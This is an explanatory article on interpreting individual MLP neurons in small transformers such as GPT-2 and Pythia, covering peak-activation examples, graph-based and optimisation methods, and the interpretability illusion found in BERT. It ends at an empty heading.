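# Interpreting single neurons in small transformers: peak activation and attribution

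## What a neuron is in a small transformer

Neuron interpretation is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers. A language model contains thousands or even millions of small numerical units called neurons. Researchers can ask which texts make a given neuron's value rise, and how that value changes what the model predicts. Two families of methods are common. In one, researchers collect the passages of text on which the neuron takes its most extreme values. In the other, attribution, they estimate how much the neuron contributed to a particular prediction, usually from gradients. Both rely on the assumption that a single neuron is a sensible thing to study, and the case for that assumption rests on the model's architecture.

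### From tokens to logits

GPT-style language models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The model stores a vector of learned numbers for every token in its vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the rest of the computation as a series of additions. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Each layer computes a vector from the stream and adds it back to the stream.

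A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its attention heads takes a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions and adds a linear transformation of that sum to the stream at the current position. After "The parents near the car", a head can bring the information that the subject is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many papers call a "feedforward network", works on each position separately. It contains the neurons. MLP blocks account for about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In GPT-2 the MLP block receives the stream after attention has added its output, while in the Pythia models the two blocks run in parallel on the same stream.

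After the last layer, the model computes a score for each vocabulary token, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the stream with that token's learned vector. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little on its own. Researchers often use a logit difference instead, which is the logit of one possible next token minus the logit of a rival. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to measure grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model. After "The parents", they subtract the logit of "is" from the logit of "are". A difference of 2 makes "are" e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "is". Because both words are forms of the same verb, the subtraction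 also removes most of what is unrelated to singular and plural.

### One neuron in numbers

The MLP block multiplies the stream by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. A neuron is one of the coordinates in the middle, read after the nonlinear function:

h = σ(w_in · x + b)

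Here h is the neuron's activation, x is the stream at one position after a rescaling step called layer normalization, w_in is the neuron's vector of input weights, b is a learned constant and σ is the nonlinear function. The neuron adds h · w_out to the stream, where w_out is its vector of output weights. The block's output is the sum of these additions over all its neurons, plus a constant in some models. Ferrando and colleagues describe w_in as a pattern detector and w_out as the value that the activation scales.

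The simplest choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output never falls below about −0.17. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. This convention loses very little in models that use GELU, because their negative activations are so small.

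Suppose the stream has three coordinates, instead of the 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, and σ is ReLU. Let x = (2, −1, 1), w_in = (1, −2, 0.5), b = −1.5 and w_out = (0, 0.5, −1). The dot product of w_in and x is 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5, and adding b gives 3. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so h = 3. The neuron adds 3 × (0, 0.5, −1) = (0, 1.5, −3) to the stream, which becomes (2, 0.5, −2). If x is (−1, 1, 1) instead, the dot product plus b is −4, so ReLU returns zero and the neuron adds nothing.

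The same arithmetic gives the neuron's effect on the prediction. Suppose this is the last layer, the vocabulary vector for "are" is (1, 2, −1), and the one for "is" is (1, 0, 1). Ignoring the final normalization, the logits for "are" and "is" are −1 and 3 before the neuron's addition, and 5 and 0 after it. The neuron therefore raises the logit difference ("are" minus "is") by 9, from −4 to 5, which takes the odds from roughly 55 to 1 against "are" to 148 to 1 in its favour. Multiplying h by the dot product of w_out with the difference between the two vocabulary vectors gives the same change, 3 × 3 = 9, without running the model twice.

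*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that this linear relation between activation and logits holds for the last MLP layer of any transformer. It therefore holds for every neuron in a one-layer model. A neuron in an earlier layer also affects the logits indirectly, because later layers compute with the residual stream it has changed.

### Gated neurons

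Llama, OLMo and Gemma use a more complicated unit. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a paper on a tool for inspecting such units, write the version with the SwiGLU function as

h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU, with a minimum of about −0.28. The neuron now has two vectors of input weights, and its activation is a product. If the gate term w_gate · x is 2 and the other term is −3, then h ≈ 1.76 × (−3) ≈ −5.3. The neuron adds a large multiple of w_out with its sign reversed, which no GELU neuron can do. If the gate term is −1 and the other term is still −3, the two negative factors give h ≈ 0.8. There are four combinations of signs, and they can go with quite different kinds of text.

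Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with a neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights closely match the vocabulary vector for "again". Both sets of input weights point roughly the opposite way, so they expected the two terms to agree in sign and the activation to be mostly positive. But 67.7 per cent of its activations combined a positive gate term with a negative second term, which makes h negative. The combination with an obvious meaning, in which both terms are negative, made up 17 per cent of cases. Its strongest examples often came where "again" was the right next word, for instance after "once". These activations reached only 1.58, so someone who looked only at the neuron's overall extremes, 3.48 and −5.12, would have missed them.

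Negative activations can also have their own meaning. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports a neuron that promotes plural verb forms when its activation is positive and singular forms when it is negative, in both English and Spanish. Treating a gated neuron as firing only when its activation is positive therefore misses what it does when its activation is negative. GPT-2 and Pythia are easier to work with partly because they have no gates.

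### Why these coordinates and no others

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognize, such as "this text is French", though they note that the field has not settled on a definition. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers. If the list could be written in other coordinates and the model would still compute the same thing, there is no reason to expect each number to track a feature.

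The residual stream can be rotated without changing the function the model computes. In the three-dimensional example, rotating the first two axes turns a vector (p, q, r) into (0.6p − 0.8q, 0.8p + 0.6q, r). The stream (2, −1, 1) becomes (2, 1, 1), and the input weights (1, −2, 0.5) become (2.2, −0.4, 0.5). Their dot product is 4.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 4.5, as before. If every matrix that takes its input from the stream or adds to it is rotated in the same way, the model computes the same function, but the individual coordinates of its stream have different values. A claim that the second coordinate "means" something would therefore be true of the original model and false of the rotated one.

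The nonlinear function removes this freedom. Suppose two values in the middle of an MLP block are (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call a coordinate system a privileged basis when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with single coordinates. A network can still spread a feature over many neurons, since the argument shows only that lining up would make a difference, not that it will happen.

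Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced layer normalization, which depends slightly on the choice of axes, with a variant that does not. Random rotations then raised the loss by less than the variation between training runs that start from different random numbers. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers also did as well as the ordinary one.

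Yet the axes of the stream in an ordinarily trained model do not look arbitrary. In a typical layer of the three researchers' model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took outlying values. They ruled out layer normalization, found strong evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Caples and Neuhaus tested this explanation on a model with 12 million parameters in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They measured excess kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which should be near zero if the axes are arbitrary. It passed 100 under Adam but stayed around zero throughout training under plain gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes. However, the run without Adam needed about sixteen times as many steps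 to reach the same loss. Training can thus make certain stream coordinates unusually large, but their size is no reason to expect each one to represent a feature.

The neurons of a transformer are the values inside the MLP block after the nonlinear function. Coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, and neither are coordinates of the MLP block's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. Some papers use the term more loosely. Caples and Neuhaus write of "neuron activations" in the residual stream, and Arora and colleagues apply "neuron basis" to MLP outputs and attention outputs too.

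Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that would preserve Llama's preference for the right verb form. They needed about a hundred times fewer MLP activations than MLP-output coordinates, and found much the same in two Gemma 2 models. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. The comparison does not prove this, because an MLP block also has several times more activations than outputs, which may leave more room for a few of them to specialize.

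### What counts as small

"Small" here covers one-layer transformers that researchers train in order to study them, the smaller models in the Pythia suite from the research group EleutherAI, and all of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, the largest of which is GPT-2 XL. An MLP block in these models usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Pythia-70M has six layers with 2,048 neurons each, about 12,000 in all. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

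At this scale a researcher can run a model over a large body of text and record every neuron's activations. Over 20 million tokens, Pythia-70M produces some 250 billion activations, or half a terabyte at two bytes each, and GPT-2 XL produces about 12 terabytes. Most projects therefore keep only summary statistics and the highest values. Even so, Gerstner and Schütze needed about five days on one high-end graphics processor to record OLMo-7B on a corpus of that size, keeping sixteen top examples for each kind of value they tracked. With the smallest models, repeating such a run on other text takes little compute, and in a one-layer model the exact route from neuron to logits is available without extra work.

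### Three questions about a neuron

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. The distinction is blurry because it depends on what counts as one feature. If "French noun" counts as one feature, a neuron that activates for French nouns is responding to a single feature. Otherwise, it is responding to a combination of two.

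Knowing what makes a neuron fire does not tell us what its firing does, which is a question about its outputs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of verb agreement in Pythia-1B, describes neurons in both ways. It describes one group by their inputs. These neurons have high activations on plural subjects, and their activations on singular subjects are about as low as on words that are not nouns. It describes a later group by their effects, since some promote the correct verb form and others appear to work against it. A neuron's output can also act on the pattern that made it fire. In the worked example, the neuron's addition to the stream reduces the stream's dot product with w_in from 4.5 to 0, which removes the pattern that activated the neuron. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions,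 and they suggest that such neurons may clear information from the stream.

It is harder to settle whether the neuron is the right unit of analysis. Elhage and colleagues thought the nonlinear function and the large number of neurons were reasons for optimism, but they found it hard to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exceptions were about 5 per cent of the way through the model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Gurnee and colleagues later found neurons in the middle layers of Pythia models that seemed dedicated to single properties, such as the language of a text. Early layers instead appeared to pack many features into overlapping sets of neurons, which is called superposition. A neuron may respond to only one feature and clearly affect the logits, but still be a poor unit of analysis if the model also represents that feature with twenty other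 neurons. Switching the neuron off (ablation) might then change almost nothing.

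## Finding the inputs that activate a neuron most

To learn what makes a neuron fire, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text and read the passages where the neuron's activation was highest. They mostly call these top examples "maximum activating dataset examples". The broader approach, extremal-activation probing, also includes the lowest activations and inputs that researchers construct themselves.

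For one neuron, the standard procedure is as follows:

1. Split a corpus into excerpts of a fixed maximum length, such as 1,024 tokens.
2. Run the model on an excerpt and record the neuron's activation at every token.
3. Score the excerpt by the highest of these activations, and note the token where it occurred.
4. Put the excerpt on a list of the k best so far. If the list is full, drop the one with the lowest score.
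5. At the end of the corpus, colour the tokens of the k remaining excerpts by their activations.
6. Read the excerpts and look for something that the brightest tokens, or the words before them, have in common.

One pass over the corpus is enough to find the top examples for every neuron, because the model computes all its activations to make each prediction. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* describes such a run on a larger model. The run searched 4 million segments of 128 tokens, found 32 top examples for each of 458,752 neurons, and took about 12 hours on a single high-end GPU.

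For many small models, the results are already public. Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda released in 2022, has a page for every neuron in 25 models, including four GPT-2 models and three Pythia models. Each page shows the 20 text excerpts that activate the neuron most. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), a paper on a tool that combines Neuroscope's data with other descriptions of neurons, gives the length of an excerpt as 1,024 tokens, while Gerstner and Schütze give it as 2,048. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for inspecting the internals of models, has announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

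### Choices that change the list

A text can become a top example only if it is in the corpus. Neuroscope's runs covered 9 billion tokens for models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 2 billion for models trained on the Pile, a more varied collection. Gerstner and Schütze used 20 million tokens for OLMo-7B. If a neuron's strongest trigger is a phrase that occurs once in every 100 million tokens, a run over 2 billion tokens should include it about 20 times, but a run over 20 million probably won't include it at all. The top examples from two corpora can also suggest different meanings for the same neuron. Many researchers therefore prefer the model's own training data, but it is not always available. Meta did not release Llama's, so the Llama run used a public collection of educational web pages.

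Excerpt length limits how much earlier text a neuron can respond to. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) gradually removed the earlier words from the top examples for neurons in a six-layer model. On average, neurons in later layers needed a much longer context to activate than neurons in early layers. Excerpt length also affects which texts make the list of top examples. Each excerpt counts only once, so a long excerpt with five strong activations takes one place, but the same text split into five excerpts might take five.

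Duplicates in the corpus remain even when each excerpt is counted only once. If the same licence notice appears in 20 documents, it can fill all 20 places on a neuron's page and hide everything else that activates the neuron.

The first token of an excerpt has nothing before it, so its activations may differ from those on the same word in the middle of a text. Gerstner and Schütze begin every text with the marker that normally ends a document, which gives the first real word something to follow. The Llama run avoided the problem by counting only the activation on each segment's 96th token, but this meant ignoring more than 99 per cent of the tokens it processed. Its published snippets show only 32 tokens before the peak, about a third of the tokens the model had processed by then, so they may leave out the words that triggered the neuron.

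Scoring excerpts by their maximum activation favours brief spikes. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0 on one three-token excerpt, and 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6 on another. The first has the higher maximum (3.0 against 1.6), but the second has the higher mean (1.5 against 1.1). The maximum works well for a neuron that responds to a particular word, but the mean is better for one that stays active throughout a passage, as a neuron for French text might.

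Either way, the list covers only the very top of the neuron's activation range. Twenty excerpts from 2 billion tokens are one per 100 million tokens, and Garde and colleagues warn that the neuron's behaviour there may not be typical. A simple check is to sample texts from lower ranges too. The researcher has to do this during the run, because the procedure discards everything outside the top k. OpenAI's neuron viewer for GPT-2 shows such samples, including some from the top 0.1 per cent and the bottom 50 per cent of activations.

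### Testing a pattern by editing the text

Neuron 456 in one of Neuroscope's one-layer models activates on " the" after " love" in what appear to be comments on arts and crafts blogs. (The spaces are part of the tokens.) The top examples all share these features, so they cannot show which ones are necessary to activate the neuron. The neuron might respond to "love the" anywhere, and the phrase might be more common on crafts blogs than in other texts. Or it might respond to enthusiasm on such blogs, and also activate on "adore the".

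The next step is to edit the text by hand and watch the activation. A researcher could move "love the" into a news report, or replace "love" with "hate" in the original blog comment. If the activation stays high in the news report, the blog setting was incidental. It is important to include texts that should leave the neuron inactive if the hypothesis is right. Otherwise, a researcher could easily settle on a description that is too broad, such as "cutlery" for a neuron that responds only to forks.

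Deleting whole words from an input can mislead, because a neuron may depend on only some of a word's tokens. Suppose a model splits "Eiffel Tower" into " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower", and a neuron activates on " Tower". If deleting "Eiffel" removes the activation, the neuron could be detecting the landmark, or it may need only " E" and "iff" and would activate just as strongly with some other token in place of "el". Replacing one token at a time would distinguish these cases, but this is slow for one neuron and impractical for thousands.

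### Neuron to Graph

Foote and colleagues automated the editing. Their program gives the model only the token with the highest activation in a top example, then adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full excerpt. The result is usually a short phrase.

The program then replaces each token of the phrase in turn with a blank padding token. If the activation falls, say from 4 to 1, the missing token was important. If it stays near 4, almost any token would work in its place. For each important token before the peak, the program gets substitutes from DistilBERT, a small language model that guesses a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. It keeps a substitute if the activation stays above half its previous value. This way, it can find triggers that never occurred in the top examples.

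Finally, the program merges all the phrases into a graph. The graph for one neuron in layer 1 shows that the neuron activates on "except" when one of several other words, such as "everyone", comes before it. If a neuron is polysemantic, its graph often has disconnected parts. One neuron's graph had three, one for a Dutch phrase containing "betrokken", one for the English phrase "a fun, over the top" and one for a phrase in Swedish.

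A graph can also predict activations on new text, so researchers can measure how well it describes the neuron. For each token, the program looks for a path in the graph that matches the token and the words before it. It returns the activation stored with that path, or zero if no path matches.

Foote and colleagues tested these predictions on all 18,432 neurons of their six-layer model. The model uses SoLU, an activation function that encourages each neuron to respond to a single feature. They built each neuron's graph from ten of its 20 excerpts on Neuroscope and tested it on the other ten. A neuron counted as firing when its activation was above half of its highest value in the training data. Precision is the share of the graph's predicted firings that occurred, and recall is the share of actual firings that it predicted. For comparison, they built two look-up tables from the same ten excerpts.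 One stores the highest activation on each token and ignores context. The other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Token look-up: precision | Token look-up: recall | Look-up with context: precision | Look-up with context: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
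| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The graphs strike a better balance than either look-up table in every layer, but they become much less accurate in later layers. In layer 5, on average, more than 60% of the firings they predict do not happen. Foote and colleagues explain that later neurons often respond to abstract concepts, which many different words can express, while a graph matches exact tokens. Ten excerpts are also too few to capture all the tokens that activate a neuron, so even the table that ignores context misses about a fifth of the firings in layer 5. The test excerpts were also top examples, so the figures do not measure how accurate the graphs would be on ordinary text.

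The survey by Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models* describes the method as limited to SoLU models. Foote and colleagues state that it also works with more common activation functions, though they expect polysemantic neurons to make the graphs less complete. Building graphs for the whole model took only about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor.

Graphs are easier to search than raw excerpts, which contain much irrelevant text. By looking for graphs in which the same token appears both as a trigger and as context, Foote and colleagues found a neuron that activates on repeated sequences of almost any kind. They also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs. Garde and colleagues searched the same model for "apple" and found eight neurons, of which five responded to the company, two to the fruit and one to something ambiguous. They also found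 seven neurons for "hello" but none for "hola", which they attribute to the English training data. However, the search could not have found a neuron that responds to "hola" only moderately, because the graphs are built from the examples that activate each neuron most.

### Constructing an extreme input

A researcher can also construct an input that makes the activation as high as possible, instead of searching a corpus for one. This is a standard technique for image models, called feature visualization or "dreaming". The researcher starts with an image, often random noise, and computes how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They then adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat both steps many times.

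Text can't be adjusted in small steps, because tokens are discrete. An optimizer can adjust the vectors that represent the tokens, but the result will rarely be the vector of an actual token, and the nearest token may not activate the neuron at all. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(p + q − 1) from a vector (p, q), in a model with only two tokens, whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An optimizer that can choose any values of p and q between 0 and 1 will arrive at (1, 1), where the activation is 1, but both actual tokens give an activation of 0.

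Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) report in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that earlier attempts to replace the choice of token with a smooth approximation failed on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and had moderate success on smaller models. Their method uses actual tokens throughout. It starts with prompts of 12 random tokens and uses gradients to shortlist 512 promising replacements for each position. It then makes 32 copies of each prompt, replaces one token in each copy with one from the shortlist, runs all the copies through the model and keeps the best. It repeats this process 300 times.

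A search for high activation alone produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore look for the prompt that maximizes

activation − λ × (average cross-entropy per token)

A token's cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after reading the words before it, so improbable text has a high average cross-entropy. The number λ sets how heavily improbable text is penalized. If λ is 1, raising the activation from 5 to 7 improves the score only if the average cross-entropy rises by less than 2. No single value suits every neuron, so the program works on eight prompts at once with values from 0.1 to 10. The results range from fluent text with a moderate activation to garbled text with a high one.

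They applied this to Pythia-12B, a larger model, and studied one neuron in layer 10. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases that introduce an example. The prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" had an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, making it slightly more probable than the average 12-token passage of the Pile, which has a cross-entropy of 3.7. The highest activation, 10.16, came from a garbled string ending in "example," with a cross-entropy of 8.16. The neuron also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo", to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie example, if". Some of these would be very hard to find in a corpus. At a cross-entropy of 4, the constructed prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

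The advantage of constructed prompts over a corpus seems to come largely from unusual text. In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues tried to align the residual stream with random directions. Searching 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better than constructed prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, which they regard as the range of ordinary text. Although this experiment used random directions rather than neurons, it suggests that a large corpus is hard to beat for finding natural triggers.

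Constructed inputs can also mislead researchers about a neuron. A string like "for EX'd example" may activate it by combining several triggers that never occur together in ordinary text. The search can get stuck because it changes only one token at a time, and a better prompt may require changing two at once. Over 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a researcher who ran the program once might have missed the pattern. A search for the maximum also misses the many unrelated prompts that produced activations of up to 5.

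Running time also limits the method to a few neurons. One run takes about 200 seconds, which is much less time than scanning a corpus for a single neuron, but running it once for each of 300,000 neurons would take nearly two years on one processor.

### Both ends of the range

Keeping a list of the lowest activations as well takes little extra work, but how useful the list is depends on the neuron's nonlinear function. GELU's output is lowest when its input is about −0.75 and practically zero when its input is −5. The lowest activations of a GELU neuron therefore come from texts that might match its input weights only slightly less than average texts do, rather than from texts that oppose them most. To find the latter, a researcher has to rank excerpts by the value before the nonlinear function, w_in · x + b.

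Gated neurons need more than two lists, because each sign of the activation can arise in two ways. GLUScope keeps separate lists for each of the four sign combinations of the gate term and the other term. Within each combination, it ranks texts separately by the gate term, the gate term after the Swish function, the other term and the final activation. With 16 texts per list, each neuron has 256 examples.

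The neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes "again" shows why the separate lists are useful. Its highest activations occurred when both terms were positive, and Gerstner and Schütze could find no pattern in them. The strongest was on "door", where the next word was "often", and the second strongest was on the end of "volcanoes", before "body". The lowest activations came from a positive gate term and a negative second term, where the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later", with no obvious link to "again". A negative gate term with a positive second term also gave no clear pattern. Gerstner and Schütze found the link to "again" only in the list for two negative terms, whose activations are comparatively weak.

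## When the strongest examples give the wrong meaning

The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B had a recognizable meaning that its highest activations did not reveal. The reverse also happens: a neuron's top examples can point clearly to a meaning that is wrong. A researcher who reads them and concludes, say, that the neuron detects song titles relies on three premises:

1. The top examples share a pattern. In this case, they all mention song titles.
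2. The pattern is not an accident of the corpus.
3. Texts that activate the neuron less strongly follow the same pattern.

The list of top examples is direct evidence only for the first premise, and that evidence is weaker than it looks because people are good at finding patterns in small sets of sentences.

### One unit, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested the inference by repeating it on different text. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer vector at the special marker placed before it, and they call each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron. For randomly selected neurons, they looked up the sentences with the highest values.

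The top sentences for coordinate 221 suggested a specific meaning in each of three datasets, but the three meanings have nothing obvious in common. On Quora, the sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and cases, including a business card and a walkie-talkie. Bolukbasi and colleagues use the term "interpretability illusion" for a pattern that is consistent within one corpus and disappears in another.

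To find out how common the illusion was, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from a single corpus. Some sets contained the top sentences for one coordinate, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 coordinates with random weights), and the rest contained random sentences. Two annotators read each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top sentences or random ones.

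| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators agreed on a pattern far more often when they read the top sentences than when they read random ones, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The top sentences for randomly drawn directions also shared patterns just as often as those for single coordinates, though there is no reason to expect BERT to represent a feature along a random direction. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a coordinate for anything in particular.

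The random sentences also show how unreliable a single reader can be. At least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random sets. Of the 58 individual verdicts on random sentences, 19 were positive, so a researcher working alone might see a pattern in a third of random lists. The annotators also had very different standards. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets. The patterns did not have to fit every sentence. In the sets that counted as meaningful, the pattern covered an average of 6.8 of the ten top sentences for a coordinate, compared with 5.05 of ten random sentences.

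### Where the patterns come from

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues give for the illusion is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. The four corpora occupied largely separate regions of BERT's vector space, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. The highest values in any direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

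This explains why the patterns differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the presence of any patterns at all to what they call local semantic coherence. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences in a corpus that lie furthest in some direction are often close together and resemble each other. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking and Alpine, while those in Brazil have large indigenous populations. Both groups of towns show a clear pattern, but neither pattern is what "north" means.

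They tested this explanation by comparing the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the corpus. The two sets overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they had not (0.010), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). But both overlaps are close to zero, so they only weakly support the conclusion that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry.

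The remaining cause is the annotators' readiness to see patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues also considered whether a few odd sentences were responsible, but the illusion persisted when they left out the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the rest, and even the furthest 10 per cent. On Quora, the furthest 1 per cent had filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 coordinates.

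The coordinates do carry some information that holds across corpora. The researchers also divided the sentences into five equal groups by a coordinate's value and counted how often common tokens occurred in each group. In any one corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 per cent of coordinate-token pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four. Top examples are a bad way to find these trends, because a sentence has many properties and the ten strongest sentences may share one unrelated to the trend. If a coordinate mixes ten concepts, its top ten sentences could even illustrate one concept each and seem to have no pattern.

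A corpus can produce patterns even in a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained Pythia models with copies whose weights were random. The study examined the units of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active units. A large language model described each unit from its top examples and used the description to judge which tokens activated it. In many settings, descriptions of units from random models did about as well as those from trained models. Units from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Such a pattern is easy to describe and requires no learning, because every token has its own vector.

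The random copies did relatively worse in the smaller models, such as Pythia-70M, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. Their results also concern autoencoder units, not neurons. But the comparison they recommend is easy to run on the neurons of a small model by randomizing the weights, collecting top examples again, and checking whether the patterns look any less convincing. Apollo Research's post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that methods which examine activations in isolation, including those of single neurons, are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model.

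### BERT's coordinates and MLP neurons

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not MLP neurons. The hidden state lacks a privileged basis, so its single coordinates should be no easier to interpret than random directions, which is what the annotators found. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, so this finding may not hold for them.

This difference is easy to overlook because the word "neuron" is the same in both cases. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) discusses the BERT study in a survey of methods for analysing MLP blocks.

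Gurnee and colleagues compared MLP neurons with random directions (random mixtures of neurons) in a Pythia model. They tested how well each could distinguish compound words such as "prime factors" from phrases containing only one of the two words. The 50 best neurons did better than the 50 best random directions. An MLP neuron is therefore more than an arbitrary direction. But a neuron that recognizes "prime factors" very well can still respond to many other phrases that the test did not include.

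### A neuron whose examples depend on corpus size

Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, written 70M.L1.N111, is such a case. Gurnee and colleagues recorded it on 300 million tokens from the test set of the Pile and found that it activated on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant"). They attribute this to superposition, since a model has to recognize many more phrases than it has neurons.

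In a run on 10 billion tokens from the Pile's training set, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples showed it activating on the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). A researcher who had only this list would probably conclude that the neuron detects a German word. The list represents the neuron's behavior less accurately than the one from the other run, even though this run was more than 30 times as large. The two runs also used different parts of the Pile, but a simple calculation shows that size alone can have this effect.

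Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on pattern A, 5 on pattern B, 1 on pattern C and zero on everything else. A is very rare, B is fairly common and C is even more common.

| Pattern | Activation | Frequency | Occurrences in 10 million tokens | Occurrences in 300 million tokens | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 token in 10 million | 1 | 30 | 0.004% |
| B | 5 | 1 token in 1,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 | 20% |
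| C | 1 | 1 token in 50 | 200,000 | 6,000,000 | 80% |

In 10 million tokens, A should occur about once. If it occurs once, the top 20 will contain one example of A and 19 of B, and the researcher will probably treat A as an outlier. There is a 37 per cent chance that A does not occur at all. In 300 million tokens, A should occur about 30 times. If each occurrence is in a different excerpt, A will fill all 20 places, and the researcher will see no sign of B.

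Neither list shows how the neuron usually behaves. About 95 per cent of the tokens that activate it are examples of C, which also accounts for most of its total activation, but C never appears in the top 20 at either corpus size. Collecting more text makes this worse, because it adds more examples of A, the rarest trigger, and these take up the list's 20 places.

### Below the top of the range

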